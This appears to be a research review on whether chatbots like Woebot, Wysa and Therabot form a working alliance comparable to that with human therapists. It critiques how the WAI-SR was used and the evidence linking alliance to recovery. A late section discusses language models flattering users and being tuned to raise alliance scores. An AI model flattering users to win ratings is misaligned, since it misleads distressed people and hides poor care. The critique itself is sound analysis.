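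About four in five eligible users are missing from these averages because they left the app or declined to answer the questions. If they had given an average bond score of 3.2, which is only a guess, the overall average would have been about 3.3 instead of 3.84. All five researchers worked for Woebot Health, and the company keeps the data private, so outsiders can't check how the people who answered differed from the rest.

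The Wysa study had a similar design but included a much smaller share of the people it approached. In December 2021, Beatty and colleagues invited 67,215 new users of the free app, which then used replies written by the company's staff. The analysis includes the 1,205 (1.8%) who agreed, finished the questions and had raised symptoms of anxiety or depression. The symptom requirement must have excluded some willing people. Within five days of installing the app, the participants gave it average scores of 3.64 overall, 3.98 for bond, 3.62 for goals and 3.33 for tasks. They gave their highest and lowest ratings to the same two statements as Woebot's users did.

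Three days later, 226 of them answered again and averaged 3.75 overall and 4.05 for bond. The abstract calls this an improvement but reports that the difference was not significant. The two averages also cover different groups, because four-fifths of the original group did not answer again. Those who answered twice had more conversations with Wysa over two weeks than the full group (7.1 against 6), so they may have liked it better from the start.

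The researchers also searched users' messages for unprompted signs of a bond. Among 950 users whose messages contained relevant keywords, 212 expressed gratitude, 87 addressed Wysa as if it were a person and 15 complained that it misunderstood or repeated itself. One wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems." Messages like this show that some users felt attached, but people also say thank you out of politeness, and the search can't show how common strong attachment was among all users. Two of the four researchers worked for Wysa, and those two designed the study.

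### Scores for generative chatbots

Socrates 2.0, from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, uses several copies of a language model with different roles. One asks the user questions about a troubling belief. The others, which the user never sees, suggest better questions and estimate whether the belief is changing. Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, tested it on 61 adults who volunteered through social media and word of mouth. Most had mild symptoms, and each could earn up to $50 for completing the assessments and interviews.

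After a month with Socrates 2.0, participants' WAI-SR scores were 14.21 for tasks, 13.67 for goals and 13.69 for bond. Each score is the sum of four items, so the averages per item are 3.55, 3.42 and 3.42, or 3.46 overall. Tasks scored highest, the reverse of Woebot and Wysa. Socrates 2.0 has a single exercise, which a researcher demonstrated to each participant beforehand, and participants had a month to see whether it helped. Some found its constant questions repetitive, which might have lowered the bond score. All the researchers worked at Rush, which developed the program.

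The trial that compared two versions of Woebot is a cleaner test of whether a language model strengthens the bond. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, found bond scores of 3.8 with the generative version and 3.6 with the scripted one after three days. With about 80 people per group, the interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 points in favour of the scripted version to 0.5 in favour of the generative one. By the end of the trial, both averaged 3.9. A table in the paper labels this score "Week 8", although the trial lasted two weeks.

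The tie is more surprising because, according to users' replies, the generative version correctly described their problem 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted version. Either being understood adds little to these four ratings, or the friendly character shared by both versions had already raised them. All fifteen researchers were Woebot Health employees when they ran the trial, but the company made both versions, so its interest in a good score for Woebot matters less when comparing the two.

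In a trial funded by Dartmouth College, users gave Therabot an average score of 3.59, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. The standard deviation was 1.27, compared with about 0.8 for the overall scores of Woebot and Wysa. Users may have disagreed more about Therabot, or the figure may describe the spread of individual answers rather than of each person's average.

Pat, a generative chatbot that coaches parents of children with difficult behaviour, received the highest scores. Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, report averages of 4.10 at weeks four and eight and 4.04 at week twelve. But the parents also attended live groups led by therapists, who reviewed their use of Pat and chose their weekly modules, so the goals and tasks that parents rated were partly the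 therapists' work. The research team included someone from ParenteAI, the company that makes Pat. Most of the 88 parents answered only once, so the steady average doesn't show that individual parents' ratings stayed steady.

### Where the human scores come from

The Woebot and Wysa papers compare their bond scores with the same two studies of human treatment. Hull, Zhang and colleagues also cite both studies in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of a chatbot called Ash. One of the two is a German study of the WAI-SR in which 88 outpatients gave their therapists a bond score of 4.00 after several sessions. The study's 243 hospital inpatients reported weaker alliances overall, so a chatbot's scores would look better compared with theirs.

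The other source is Jasper, Weise and colleagues (2014), *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial*, whose participants had chronic tinnitus. The bond score for group CBT, 3.80, comes from 26 people. According to the trial's main report, *Internet-based guided self-help versus group cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic tinnitus* (2014), the researchers assigned 43 people to group therapy, so about 40% are missing from the alliance figures. People with tinnitus may want different things from a therapist than people with depression do, and in a group they share the therapist's attention.

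These small samples leave the human averages very uncertain. The 95% interval for the outpatients' bond score runs from about 3.84 to 4.16, and for group CBT from about 3.5 to 4.1. Woebot's average is precise because it comes from 36,070 users. Beatty and colleagues add two groups of patients with depression: 24 people in face-to-face therapy, who gave a bond score of 3.60, and 73 in a mix of face-to-face and online CBT, who gave 4.10. A chatbot that scored 3.9 for bond would therefore be above one human benchmark for depression and below the other.

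Guided internet programmes, in which a therapist supports the patient online, are a closer comparison for an app. In the tinnitus trial, 38 people in such a programme answered the same questionnaire after weeks two, five and nine. Jasper and colleagues found that these patients took longer to form a strong alliance than people in group therapy, who generally gave higher ratings. Darcy and colleagues report that Woebot's bond score was higher than the internet programme's. For therapy delivered by text, *Responsible Relations* gives an average alliance score of 5.66 out of 7, compared with 5.87 for face-to-face therapy.

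The table gives these figures on a scale from 1 to 5, with an asterisk marking scores converted from seven-point scales. The table also includes *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a recent trial of human therapy for generalised anxiety. Its patients gave overall scores of 5.92 and 5.87 out of 7 at the end of treatment.

| Program or treatment, and source | Who answered | When | Bond | Overall |
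|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot, Darcy and colleagues | 36,070 new users | Within 5 days | 3.84 | 3.36 |
| Wysa, Beatty and colleagues | 1,205 new users with symptoms | Within 5 days | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Wysa, the same study | 226 of those users | 3 days later | 4.05 | 3.75 |
| Socrates 2.0, Held and colleagues | 61 volunteers | 1 month | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| Scripted Woebot, Campellone and colleagues | 79 adults assigned | Day 3, then 2 weeks | 3.6, then 3.9 | Not measured |
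| Generative Woebot, the same trial | 81 adults assigned | Day 3, then 2 weeks | 3.8, then 3.9 | Not measured |
| Therabot, Center for Technology and Behavioral Health | Trial participants given Therabot | Within 4 weeks | Not given | 3.59 |
| Pat with therapist-led groups, Mostovoy and colleagues | 54, 43 and 20 parents | Weeks 4, 8 and 12 | Not given | 4.10, 4.10, 4.04 |
| Outpatient therapy, cited by Beatty and colleagues | 88 German outpatients | After several sessions | 4.00 | Not given |
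| Group CBT, Jasper and colleagues | 26 people with tinnitus | During treatment | 3.80 | Not given |
| Face-to-face therapy, cited by Beatty and colleagues | 24 people with depression | Not given | 3.60 | Not given |
| Face-to-face and online CBT, cited by Beatty and colleagues | 73 people with depression | Not given | 4.10 | Not given |
| Therapy by text, *Responsible Relations* | Average of several studies | Mostly early in treatment | Not given | 4.11* |
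| Two therapies for anxiety, *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* | Patients in a trial | End of treatment | Not given | 4.28*, 4.25* |

The chatbots' bond scores overlap with those of human therapists. Chatbots that people used without a therapist have overall scores about 0.4 to 0.9 points below the human figures. Part of that gap may come from the conversion, and part from timing, because patients who reach the end of therapy have had months to settle on goals and many dissatisfied patients have dropped out. But the overall score also includes goals and tasks, on which Woebot and Wysa scored lower than on bond.

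### What "comparable" rests on

Darcy and colleagues base the "human-level bonds" of their title on the bond subscale alone. They compared Woebot's score of 3.84 with the published scores of 4.0 and 3.8 and judged them similar, without a statistical test. In their discussion, they describe "working alliance scores" in general as comparable to those for human services, although their abstract and results compare only bond scores. They class a bond score of 3.45 or more as high, a threshold they took from the tinnitus study. Socrates 2.0's bond score of 3.42 is just below that threshold.

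Beatty and colleagues make the same comparison, also without a statistical test. Wysa's bond score was similar to that of the German outpatients, only 0.02 lower. But the app users had chosen to answer within days of starting, while the patients had attended several sessions, and the comparison leaves out the goal and task scores.

Campellone and colleagues instead compare the generative Woebot with earlier chatbots. They call its bond scores comparable, citing the Woebot and Wysa studies. Their introduction cites the same two papers to support the claim that programs can form bonds comparable to those with human therapists. Those citations lead back to the same German outpatients and tinnitus patients, and add no new human data.

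Held and colleagues describe Socrates 2.0's alliance scores as "above-average" but don't say which average they mean. The scores are above the midpoint of the scale, but so are all the human scores in the table. Mostovoy and colleagues call the alliance with Pat strong but don't compare it with a therapist's.

The Therabot paper called the alliance comparable to "norms reported in an outpatient" sample, as quoted by Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a news report on the trial. The people in that sample were not part of the trial. Dartmouth's announcement said the alliance was in line with what patients report for in-person providers, and The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) said Therabot received ratings comparable to those of human providers. Readers could easily think the trial's participants had rated both, but the trial assigned nobody to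 a therapist.

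## Whether the inventory is valid for software

Comparing a chatbot's score with a therapist's makes sense only if the Working Alliance Inventory measures the same thing in both cases. A questionnaire can be valid for one purpose and not another, so evidence that the inventory is valid for psychotherapy patients doesn't establish that it is valid for people who use an app.

Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a questionnaire is valid. The items should fit the concept, and people should make the intended judgement when they answer them. The answers should group together as the theory predicts. Scores should differ from those on questionnaires about other things, such as satisfaction, and they should predict the outcome that the theory links them to, which for the alliance is recovery.

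The evidence for the inventory's validity has gaps even with human therapists. Paap and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of the inventory from 23 countries, published between 1989 and 2021. According to *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research*, an editorial that summarises the review, most of the studies lacked evidence on content, factor structure or reliability, and their findings conflicted on whether the inventory measures something distinct from related concepts.

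### Items that suit a program badly

Replacing the word "therapist" can produce odd statements. *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance* gives an example from the Agnew Relationship Measure, another alliance questionnaire, in which a statement that the clinician seems bored or impatient is applied to a program. Nearly all users would presumably deny that a program seems bored, so the item would raise everyone's score without distinguishing a strong alliance from a weak one.

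Some WAI-SR items are strange when applied to software. Darcy and colleagues asked Woebot's users whether it cared about them even when they did things it did not approve of, and the average answer was 3.54 out of 5. A scripted program has no opinion of what its users do, so the users may have meant only that Woebot stayed friendly whatever they typed.

The goal items have a more practical problem. On average, users rated the statement that they and Woebot were working towards mutually agreed goals at 3.54, but the statement that they collaborated on setting them at only 2.88. An app user can agree to a goal by tapping a button, whereas agreement in therapy normally comes out of a discussion.

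*Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of a Polish chatbot called Fido, describes the goal and task items as less relevant because users decide their own goals and tasks as they go along. It therefore reports the bond score separately as well as the overall average. Psychiatrists often chose "not applicable" in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. On a form without that option, people who doubt that an item applies still have to give it a score.

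### What people mean by their answers

A user who rates "I believe Woebot likes me" 5 might mean that its messages are friendly, that its designers care about people like her, or that the program has feelings. She might also be playing along with a character. Researchers can find out by asking people to explain their answers aloud as they fill in the form, but Darcy and colleagues did not. Woebot's scripts included reminders that it was not a real person, so probably few users believed it literally liked them.

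The answer options also vary. Participants in *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* rated a chatbot called Roby from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", instead of the usual "seldom" to "always". Averages from the two scales may not be comparable, even though both run from 1 to 5. Someone who thinks that Roby always appreciates her, but only slightly, could choose "always" on the frequency scale and mild agreement on the agreement scale.

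### Whether the answers form three groups

Bordin's theory predicts that answers to the twelve items will form three related groups, for bond, goals and tasks. Researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which items belong together, then calculate how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which approaches 1 when the fit is good.

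Mostovoy and colleagues, who studied the parenting chatbot Pat, justify using the WAI-SR by citing internal consistency above 0.80, correlations above 0.64 with another alliance questionnaire, and acceptable to good fit for the three-factor model. But these results come from human psychotherapy, and their own sample of 88 parents was small for retesting that structure.

Woebot's 36,070 users would have been more than enough. Darcy and colleagues report no factor analysis, however, only an internal consistency (Cronbach's α) of 0.89. With twelve items, that requires an average correlation of just 0.40 between them:

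α = (12 × 0.40) / (1 + 11 × 0.40) ≈ 0.89

A general liking for the app could produce such a figure on its own. The published standard deviations imply an average correlation of about 0.57 between the bond, goals and tasks subscales, because the spread of the overall score depends on how closely the three move together. Users apparently didn't treat all twelve statements as the same question, but the correlation can't show that their answers divide into Bordin's three parts.

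Two studies of related programs suggest that the inventory may have only two parts. *The Association of Therapeutic Alliance With Long-Term Outcome* used a version for internet programmes in which a psychologist supports the patient. Its bond items concern the psychologist, while its task and goal items concern the program. An earlier confirmatory factor analysis had supported two factors, one for the bond and one for tasks and goals together. In the depression trial, the internal consistencies of these factors were 0.89 and 0.93. The division isn't surprising, since the form asks about the psychologist and the program separately.

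Xu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, found a similar division for chatbots used without human support. Their 56 participants used Wysa and Youper over four weeks, and the ratings formed one factor for emotional support and another for practical help towards goals. The sample was small for factor analysis, and the two chatbots had similar styles and no memory of past conversations. If the result holds, the usual overall score gives practical help twice the weight of emotional support, because eight of the twelve items cover goals and tasks.

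### Alliance, satisfaction and rapport

*How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* distinguishes the alliance from satisfaction with a product, which concerns qualities such as attractiveness and ease of use. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but to show that users make it, researchers would have to give them both questionnaires and test whether the two sets of answers measure different things. Xu and colleagues found that trust and satisfaction were associated with the two kinds of support, and they interpret both as results of supportive, effective conversations. The influence could also run the other way, since people who enjoy an app may rate everything about it more generously.

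The psychiatric intake experiment compared a language model with a version given extra training in simulated interviews. The psychiatrists playing patients ticked 82% of the items on a checklist of good communication for the trained version and 65% for the original. They reported that the trained version built rapport in 76% of interviews, compared with 56% for the original. Yet both versions averaged about 2.5 on the WAI-SR, and other psychiatrists, who read only the transcripts, also found no clear difference in how well the two fostered the relationship. The inventory may be insensitive to rapport, or one interview may be too short for rapport to become an alliance. Too many alliance ratings are missing to tell which explanation is right.

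*Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* notes early signs that in digital programs, goal and task scores predict recovery better than bond scores do. The claims of human-level alliance for Woebot and Wysa, however, are based on bond scores.

### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works the same way in two groups. A standard model of one item shows what that requires:

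*x* = τ + λη + ε

Here *x* is a person's answer and η is the true strength of their alliance, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept τ is the answer expected from someone with an average alliance. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the alliance strengthens by one unit, and ε is everything else that affects the answer, including chance.

Take an invented example for the item about being liked. The loading is 0.8 for therapists and chatbots alike. The intercept is 3.4 for therapists but 3.9 for chatbots, because a program that greets everyone warmly and never looks tired makes it easier to say yes. Two people with equally strong alliances, both at η = 0.5, would give different answers on average:

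therapist: 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.8

chatbot: 3.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.3

The half-point difference comes entirely from the intercept. Suppose that both groups average 3.8. The therapist's patients still have an alliance of 0.5, but the chatbot's users have one of (3.8 − 3.9) / 0.8, or about −0.13. The scores are equal although the alliances differ by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Woebot's bond score of 3.84 is almost the same as the 3.80 for group CBT, but the underlying alliances could differ by a similar amount.

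The bias could also favour therapists. People who find it silly to be asked whether software likes them may choose the lowest answer, even if the program has become important to them. The chatbot's intercept would then be lower, and its score would understate the relationship.

Loadings matter as well. If λ were 0.3 for chatbots, a one-unit increase in the alliance would raise the answer by only 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for a therapist. Researchers who followed both groups over time could wrongly conclude that the alliance with the chatbot had hardly grown.

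Researchers test invariance in steps. They first check that the same items group together in both samples (configural invariance), then require equal loadings (metric invariance), and finally equal intercepts (scalar invariance). Average scores are comparable only if the model still fits at the last step. Researchers commonly accept a drop in the comparative fit index (CFI) of no more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

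*Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* reports a successful test of a questionnaire about attitudes to mental health chatbots. When the researchers compared men and women, the CFI stayed at 1.000 throughout. The SRMR, which measures the mismatch between the model and the data, rose from 0.026 to 0.035 and then 0.050, which is still low. Men's and women's average attitudes on this scale are therefore reasonably comparable.

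No published study appears to have used this test to compare WAI-SR responses from patients of human therapists and users of chatbots. The closest work is probably *Conceptual Invariance, Trajectories, and Outcome Associations of Working Alliance*, which compared internet programmes with and without human guidance. To avoid items like the one about boredom, it kept only four that experts and users had judged relevant, such as "The program is supportive." Everyone in the study rated a programme, so it doesn't show how people rate a therapist.

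Even if the inventory passed the test, its scores could still be biased. If a chatbot raised the intercept of every item in proportion to the item's loading, the answers would look the same as if the alliance were stronger. The test would miss this because it detects only items that are out of line with the rest.

Researchers could investigate this by randomly assigning people to text sessions with a therapist or a chatbot, then telling half of each group that their partner was human and the other half that it was software. If scores depended on the label regardless of the replies, the belief would be changing either the relationship or the way people answer. In the Chinese trial in which undergraduates passed as an AI, none of the people they treated reported suspecting a human, so presenting a human as software has proved practical. Telling distressed people that a chatbot is human would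 be much harder to justify.

### The client's perception

There is a good case that the inventory needs no such defence, because the client form has only ever measured the client's perception. A client who feels respected and thinks she and her therapist share a goal gives high ratings, even if the therapist privately dislikes her or has forgotten what they agreed last week. Researchers count those ratings as a strong alliance without checking them against the therapist's feelings. They use clients' ratings because they help predict how therapy turns out.

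On this view, the feeling of having an ally is what helps a patient do difficult work. If a program can produce that feeling, the form can record it. In *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about curiosity. They suggest that whether a program's curiosity is authentic may matter less for users than whether they perceive it as authentic.

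### A partner able to hold a goal

Other writers think the items aren't valid for software because shared goals, agreement and mutual regard require a partner capable of them. Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) argue in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* that conversational AI can't be an equal conversation partner the way a human therapist can, and that its use should be limited to specific functions.

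The inventory's statement about mutually agreed goals is hard to apply to software. Suppose a dangerously underweight patient asks for help losing more weight. A therapist can refuse, so if she agrees to a different goal, that is a real agreement. A program that adopts whatever goal the user types has not agreed to anything, so the statement is false however strongly the user endorses it.

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* raises a related problem about the bond by arguing that therapists often have to compare a patient's emotions with their own, which requires them to have emotions. A client who wrongly thinks that her therapist likes her still has a relationship with the therapist, but on this view an app's user is rating a relationship that doesn't exist. Sedlakova has since proposed in DIZH's *DSI Insights* (2025) that people should think of conversational AI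 as a fictional character instead of a digital therapist.

Defenders of the inventory can reply that most users know they are talking to a program. Woebot's users rated the statement that it liked them 3.89 on average, despite reminders that it was not a person, so many of them must have been using the word "liked" loosely. If such answers still predict recovery, it matters little whether they are literally true. Some chatbots can also store a goal, return to it a week later and object to a harmful one. That may be enough for the items about tasks and goals to apply, even if it isn't enough for the items about liking.

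The critics reply that a score can be useful for predicting recovery without measuring an alliance. Hope, for example, might also predict recovery, but it isn't an agreement between two parties.

The philosophical objection is weakest for the tasks, since an exercise can give someone a new way of looking at a problem regardless of who or what suggested it. The objection is strongest for the bond, yet Woebot and Wysa scored highest there, so people probably interpret the bond items differently from how they were originally meant.

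### A different relation

A third group of researchers accepts that users have a relationship with the program but thinks this relationship needs its own concept and scale. *From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl et al., 2026), a viewpoint article, proposes the term "digital therapeutic nexus", meaning a connection between two different kinds of thing. The article cites research on people who consider a chatbot a friend. They valued its availability, its personal attention and the chance to confide in it, whereas human friendships depended more on reciprocity, similarity and intimacy.

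The proposal divides conversations into three levels. At the informational level, a program answers questions or gives instructions, such as the steps of a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, it responds to the user's feelings and asks follow-up questions but avoids disagreement. At the transformational level, it remembers the user's history, challenges the user when that would help, and detects and repairs damage to the relationship.

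Brünahl argues that no current system has reached the transformational level, and would use an adapted alliance scale only for systems that have. Below that level, Brünahl describes an apparent bond as "perceived alignment" and apparent agreement on goals as the program mirroring what the user said. The reasoning comes from psychotherapy, where therapists sometimes have to question a patient's beliefs, which can strain the alliance. Repairing that strain often strengthens the alliance, but a program that never disagrees creates no strain to repair.

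The argument concerns something real that the WAI-SR could easily miss, but its rule for when to measure is too strict. Some patients agree with their therapist from the first session, and nobody would withhold the questionnaire from them for that reason. If researchers measured the alliance only in the best systems, they also couldn't learn whether a weaker relation helps or harms people. The description of chatbots as flatterers that avoid confrontation is too sweeping, because even a scripted program can ask a student for evidence against her belief that a friend is sick of her.

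A defender of the inventory would add that a new scale gives up the comparison with human therapists. Brünahl would likely answer that the comparison was never sound, which seems right for now. It is sensible to measure the client's perception when comparing two versions of a chatbot or following its users over time, and the philosophical dispute hardly matters for those uses. But a claim that software matches a therapist needs evidence on intercepts, which is still missing.

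### Scales built for software

Researchers have tried to build better questionnaires since at least 2018, when Katherine Berry, Sandra Bucci and colleagues adapted the Agnew measure for mobile health apps. They dropped some items and added new ones. Brünahl considers this scale, the mobile Agnew Relationship Measure, especially promising because it does more than replace "therapist" with "app", and calls its statistical properties encouraging. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory followed in 2022. It has six items based on the WAI, and its developers validated it for a smartphone app that people used without human guidance.

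*How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* reports the criticism that both scales still base their idea of a relationship on human therapy and leave out what is specific to technology.

Several later scales try to include features specific to digital care. The eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory, for example, has three subscales that cover both these features and the conventional alliance. According to *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, researchers can use the subscales to test whether the digital features form a separate part of the relationship and how each part relates to recovery. The inventory's developers also checked its themes with qualitative analysis.

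In *Development of a digital therapeutic alliance scale (MM-DTA)*, Tong, Lederman and colleagues (2025) used surveys and factor analysis to build a scale for fully automated mental health apps. The exploratory questionnaire by Xu and colleagues is more specific to chatbots, since it is based on responses from people who use them. Their results also suggest that users value control over the conversation, which the WAI-SR doesn't measure.

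*Measuring Alliance Toward Embodied Virtual Therapists in the Era of Automated Treatments* presents a scale to measure people's alliance with animated therapists who guide them through feared situations in virtual reality. It also describes an earlier adaptation of the WAI for virtual reality, which used 75 people from three studies of treatments for fear of flying, fear of cockroaches and adjustment disorder.

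A new scale can also define the alliance too broadly. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, a review of 23 studies, expands Bordin's three parts to include user engagement and the "facilitators and barriers" that influence treatment results. If the alliance includes whatever influences the results, it will predict them by definition. Engagement is also better measured separately, because researchers want to know whether a stronger alliance makes people use a program more.

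A small set of neutral items might work better for comparing chatbots with therapists than either a reworded inventory or a scale about apps. For example, "I can express my thoughts and feelings openly" makes sense for both. Researchers could give everyone these items, add separate ones for each kind of treatment, and then test the shared items for invariance.

### Other reasons for a high score

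Users might rate a chatbot highly on statements about support and respect because it is easy to use, free or available at night, although none of these qualities is an alliance. People also readily attribute thoughts and feelings to machines, especially those with humanlike features, as ELIZA's users did in the 1960s. A high bond score may partly reflect this tendency, which would apply to almost any program that chats.

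A good printed workbook might score well on the task items, since its exercises could give readers new ways of looking at their problems. It should score badly on the bond items, because few people believe that a workbook likes them. Woebot scored higher on bond than an internet-based CBT programme did, which suggests that a conversational character raises bond scores, although the programme's users had tinnitus and the two studies recruited people very differently.

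Software may need much less to score well on the other subscales, goals and tasks. People can evidently give respectable ratings on these items to a fairly simple program with clear exercises. In a trial of an automated programme for insomnia, an avatar with a recorded voice guided people through CBT. Its goal and task scores equalled or exceeded those of a therapist-led internet programme for tinnitus. Its task score was similar to that of outpatient therapy, but its goal score was lower.

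Researchers could easily give a reworded inventory to both groups in a trial like Limbic Care's, so that one group rates the chatbot and the other rates the PDF workbooks. If the workbooks matched part of the chatbot's score, that part could not come from a relationship with the chatbot.

A more worrying case would be a chatbot that praises everything the user writes and accepts every goal, but teaches nothing. If a user gave it 4.5 for bond, 4.5 for goals and 2.0 for tasks, its overall score would be 3.67, slightly above the 3.64 that Wysa's users gave. A good therapist could get the same score after questioning a patient's excuses for avoiding her family. The patient might be annoyed and give 3.5 for bond and 3.5 for goals, but admit that the session was useful and give 4.0 for tasks.

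The numbers are invented, but the risk is realistic because language models tend to agree with their users. Brünahl cites a comparison of written replies in which raters found a chatbot more empathetic than human psychotherapists, though the therapists asked more clarifying questions and explored harmful patterns more. Cavalera and colleagues argue that therapists help partly by differing from the patient's point of view in well-judged ways, which a program that mirrors its user can't do. Shukla, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Centered Care*, warn that designing a chatbot to maximise the bond may create only an appearance of connection.

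A company that trained its chatbot to raise WAI-SR scores could make it more flattering. Reporting the three subscales separately would make this easier to notice, though users who enjoy the praise may also score the task items generously.

### Ratings with a therapist competence scale

Trained observers can judge what a chatbot does without relying on how its users feel about it. Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark did this with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors and researchers use to assess human CBT therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment.

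Sixty-five university students with mild to moderate problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second language model monitored the conversation and controlled when the chatbot moved from making contact to understanding the problem, then to trying a technique and closing the session. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts out of 66, with 40 as the usual threshold for competence.

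The chatbot reached the threshold of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in a meta-analysis of 18 earlier studies. Because the human average is barely above the threshold, nearly half of therapists' sessions would also fall below it if their scores were spread evenly around that average.

The difference also depends on which human studies the chatbot is compared with. According to *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the paper's preprint, the chatbot did 0.30 standard deviations worse than therapists overall. Against the six high-quality studies, the gap was 0.08 and not significant. Against five medium-quality studies, the chatbot did 0.52 better. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mainly from the remaining six studies, presumably the weakest. If each study counted equally, therapists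 in those six would have outscored the chatbot by about 1.2 standard deviations.

The chatbot did better than therapists on general skills, such as showing warmth and working collaboratively, but worse on techniques specific to CBT. It had trouble identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding students to their own conclusions and adapting its methods to the individual. Users of Woebot and Wysa, which are quite different programs from this chatbot, similarly rated the bond above the tasks. This agreement between observers and users makes it less likely that the bond scores reflect only politeness, but it also weakens the case for treating them as evidence of good therapy.

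An earlier test was less favourable to software. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that Acevedo and colleagues had one psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 treat the same role-playing patient by text for 45 minutes each. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees read the transcripts without knowing that AI was involved. Of these, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. The blinding was good, but a single session from each can't represent therapists or chatbots in general, and the model is now very old.

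Herbener's raters knew they were judging an AI, which may have shifted their scores in either direction. They also read transcripts, although the scale's designers intended it for recordings, in which raters can hear tone of voice. The human scores came from other studies, with different patients and raters, so this comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the comparisons based on the WAI-SR. The students had one session each, and the study excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder.

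Herbener points out that skilful technique doesn't guarantee that patients get better, and that the scale may miss habits peculiar to language models, such as excessive agreement. He also asks whether a chatbot's expressions of regard have the same effect as a therapist's once clients know they come from a machine. Researchers could begin to answer that by collecting alliance scores, competence ratings and later symptoms from the same sessions, then checking how people fare after a session that felt warm but that trained raters considered poor.

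## Whether a stronger alliance leads to improvement

Patients who rate the alliance with a human therapist highly tend to improve more. Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 psychotherapy studies in 2018 and found an average correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two measures have in common, which is about 8%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average alliance.

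Psychologists have argued for decades about whether trusting a therapist helps patients recover or recovering leads them to trust the therapist. In a 1990 study of 25 depressed patients, Robert DeRubeis and Michael Feeley found that alliance did not predict later improvement, but improvement predicted a better alliance later. In 2014, Fredrik Falkenström and colleagues found that alliance still predicted outcome after they adjusted for earlier improvement. Flückiger's group analysed 17 studies in 2020 and found that alliance and improvement predicted each other from session to session early in treatment. The alliance therefore probably contributes to recovery in human therapy, but less than the raw correlation suggests.

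### The chain in the Kai trial

The most prominent figures for a chatbot come from the Kai trial. In the abstract of their April paper, Shoshani and colleagues report that perceived alliance was associated with engagement (β = 0.31) and with symptom improvement (β = −0.58). A β of 0.31 means that when one measure is one standard deviation higher, the other tends to be 0.31 standard deviations higher. The minus sign means that a stronger alliance was associated with fewer symptoms. Taken literally, the second figure implies that the link between alliance and improvement is twice as strong with Kai as with human therapists.

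The −0.58 seems to describe a different link. ReachMD gives it as the association between engagement and improvement, and Shoshani told HCPLive that alliance predicted engagement, which in turn predicted improvement. This is a mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing is linked to another through something in between. It uses two equations:

engagement = *a* × alliance + error

symptom change = *b* × engagement + *c*′ × alliance + error

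Here *a* is the link from alliance to engagement, *b* is the link from engagement to symptoms among people with equal alliances, and *c*′ is whatever link between alliance and symptoms doesn't pass through engagement. The indirect effect is the product of the two paths:

*a* × *b* = 0.31 × (−0.58) ≈ −0.18

ReachMD reports the same −0.18, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.10. If the model is right, a student whose alliance was one standard deviation above average improved by an extra 0.18 standard deviations because she used Kai more. That would be less than one point on the GAD-7.

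The researchers measured the alliance with 15 items adapted from a scale for rating counsellors, covering warmth, empathy and professionalism, rather than with the Working Alliance Inventory. The ISRCTN registration lists this questionnaire only at three months, when treatment ended, whereas engagement was the number of messages students had sent by then. In the model, a rating given at the end therefore causes behaviour over the previous twelve weeks. Students may well have formed their opinion of Kai in the first week, but a questionnaire at the end can't show that. By then, 39% of them had stopped using the program and would have been rating it from memory.

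The chain does have one thing in its favour: the researchers predicted it in the registration instead of finding it afterwards.

The second link, from engagement to improvement, has some further support. In their July paper, Shoshani and colleagues found that every 100 messages a student sent were associated with a final GAD-7 score about 1.1 points lower, after adjusting for her starting score and personal characteristics. The average student sent 221 messages, so under this model someone who sent none would have finished about 2.5 points worse than average. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was 2.1 points, close to what one would expect if the messages themselves caused the improvement. The match could be a coincidence, because students who were recovering anyway may have written more. The finding also doesn't explain why some students wrote more than others.

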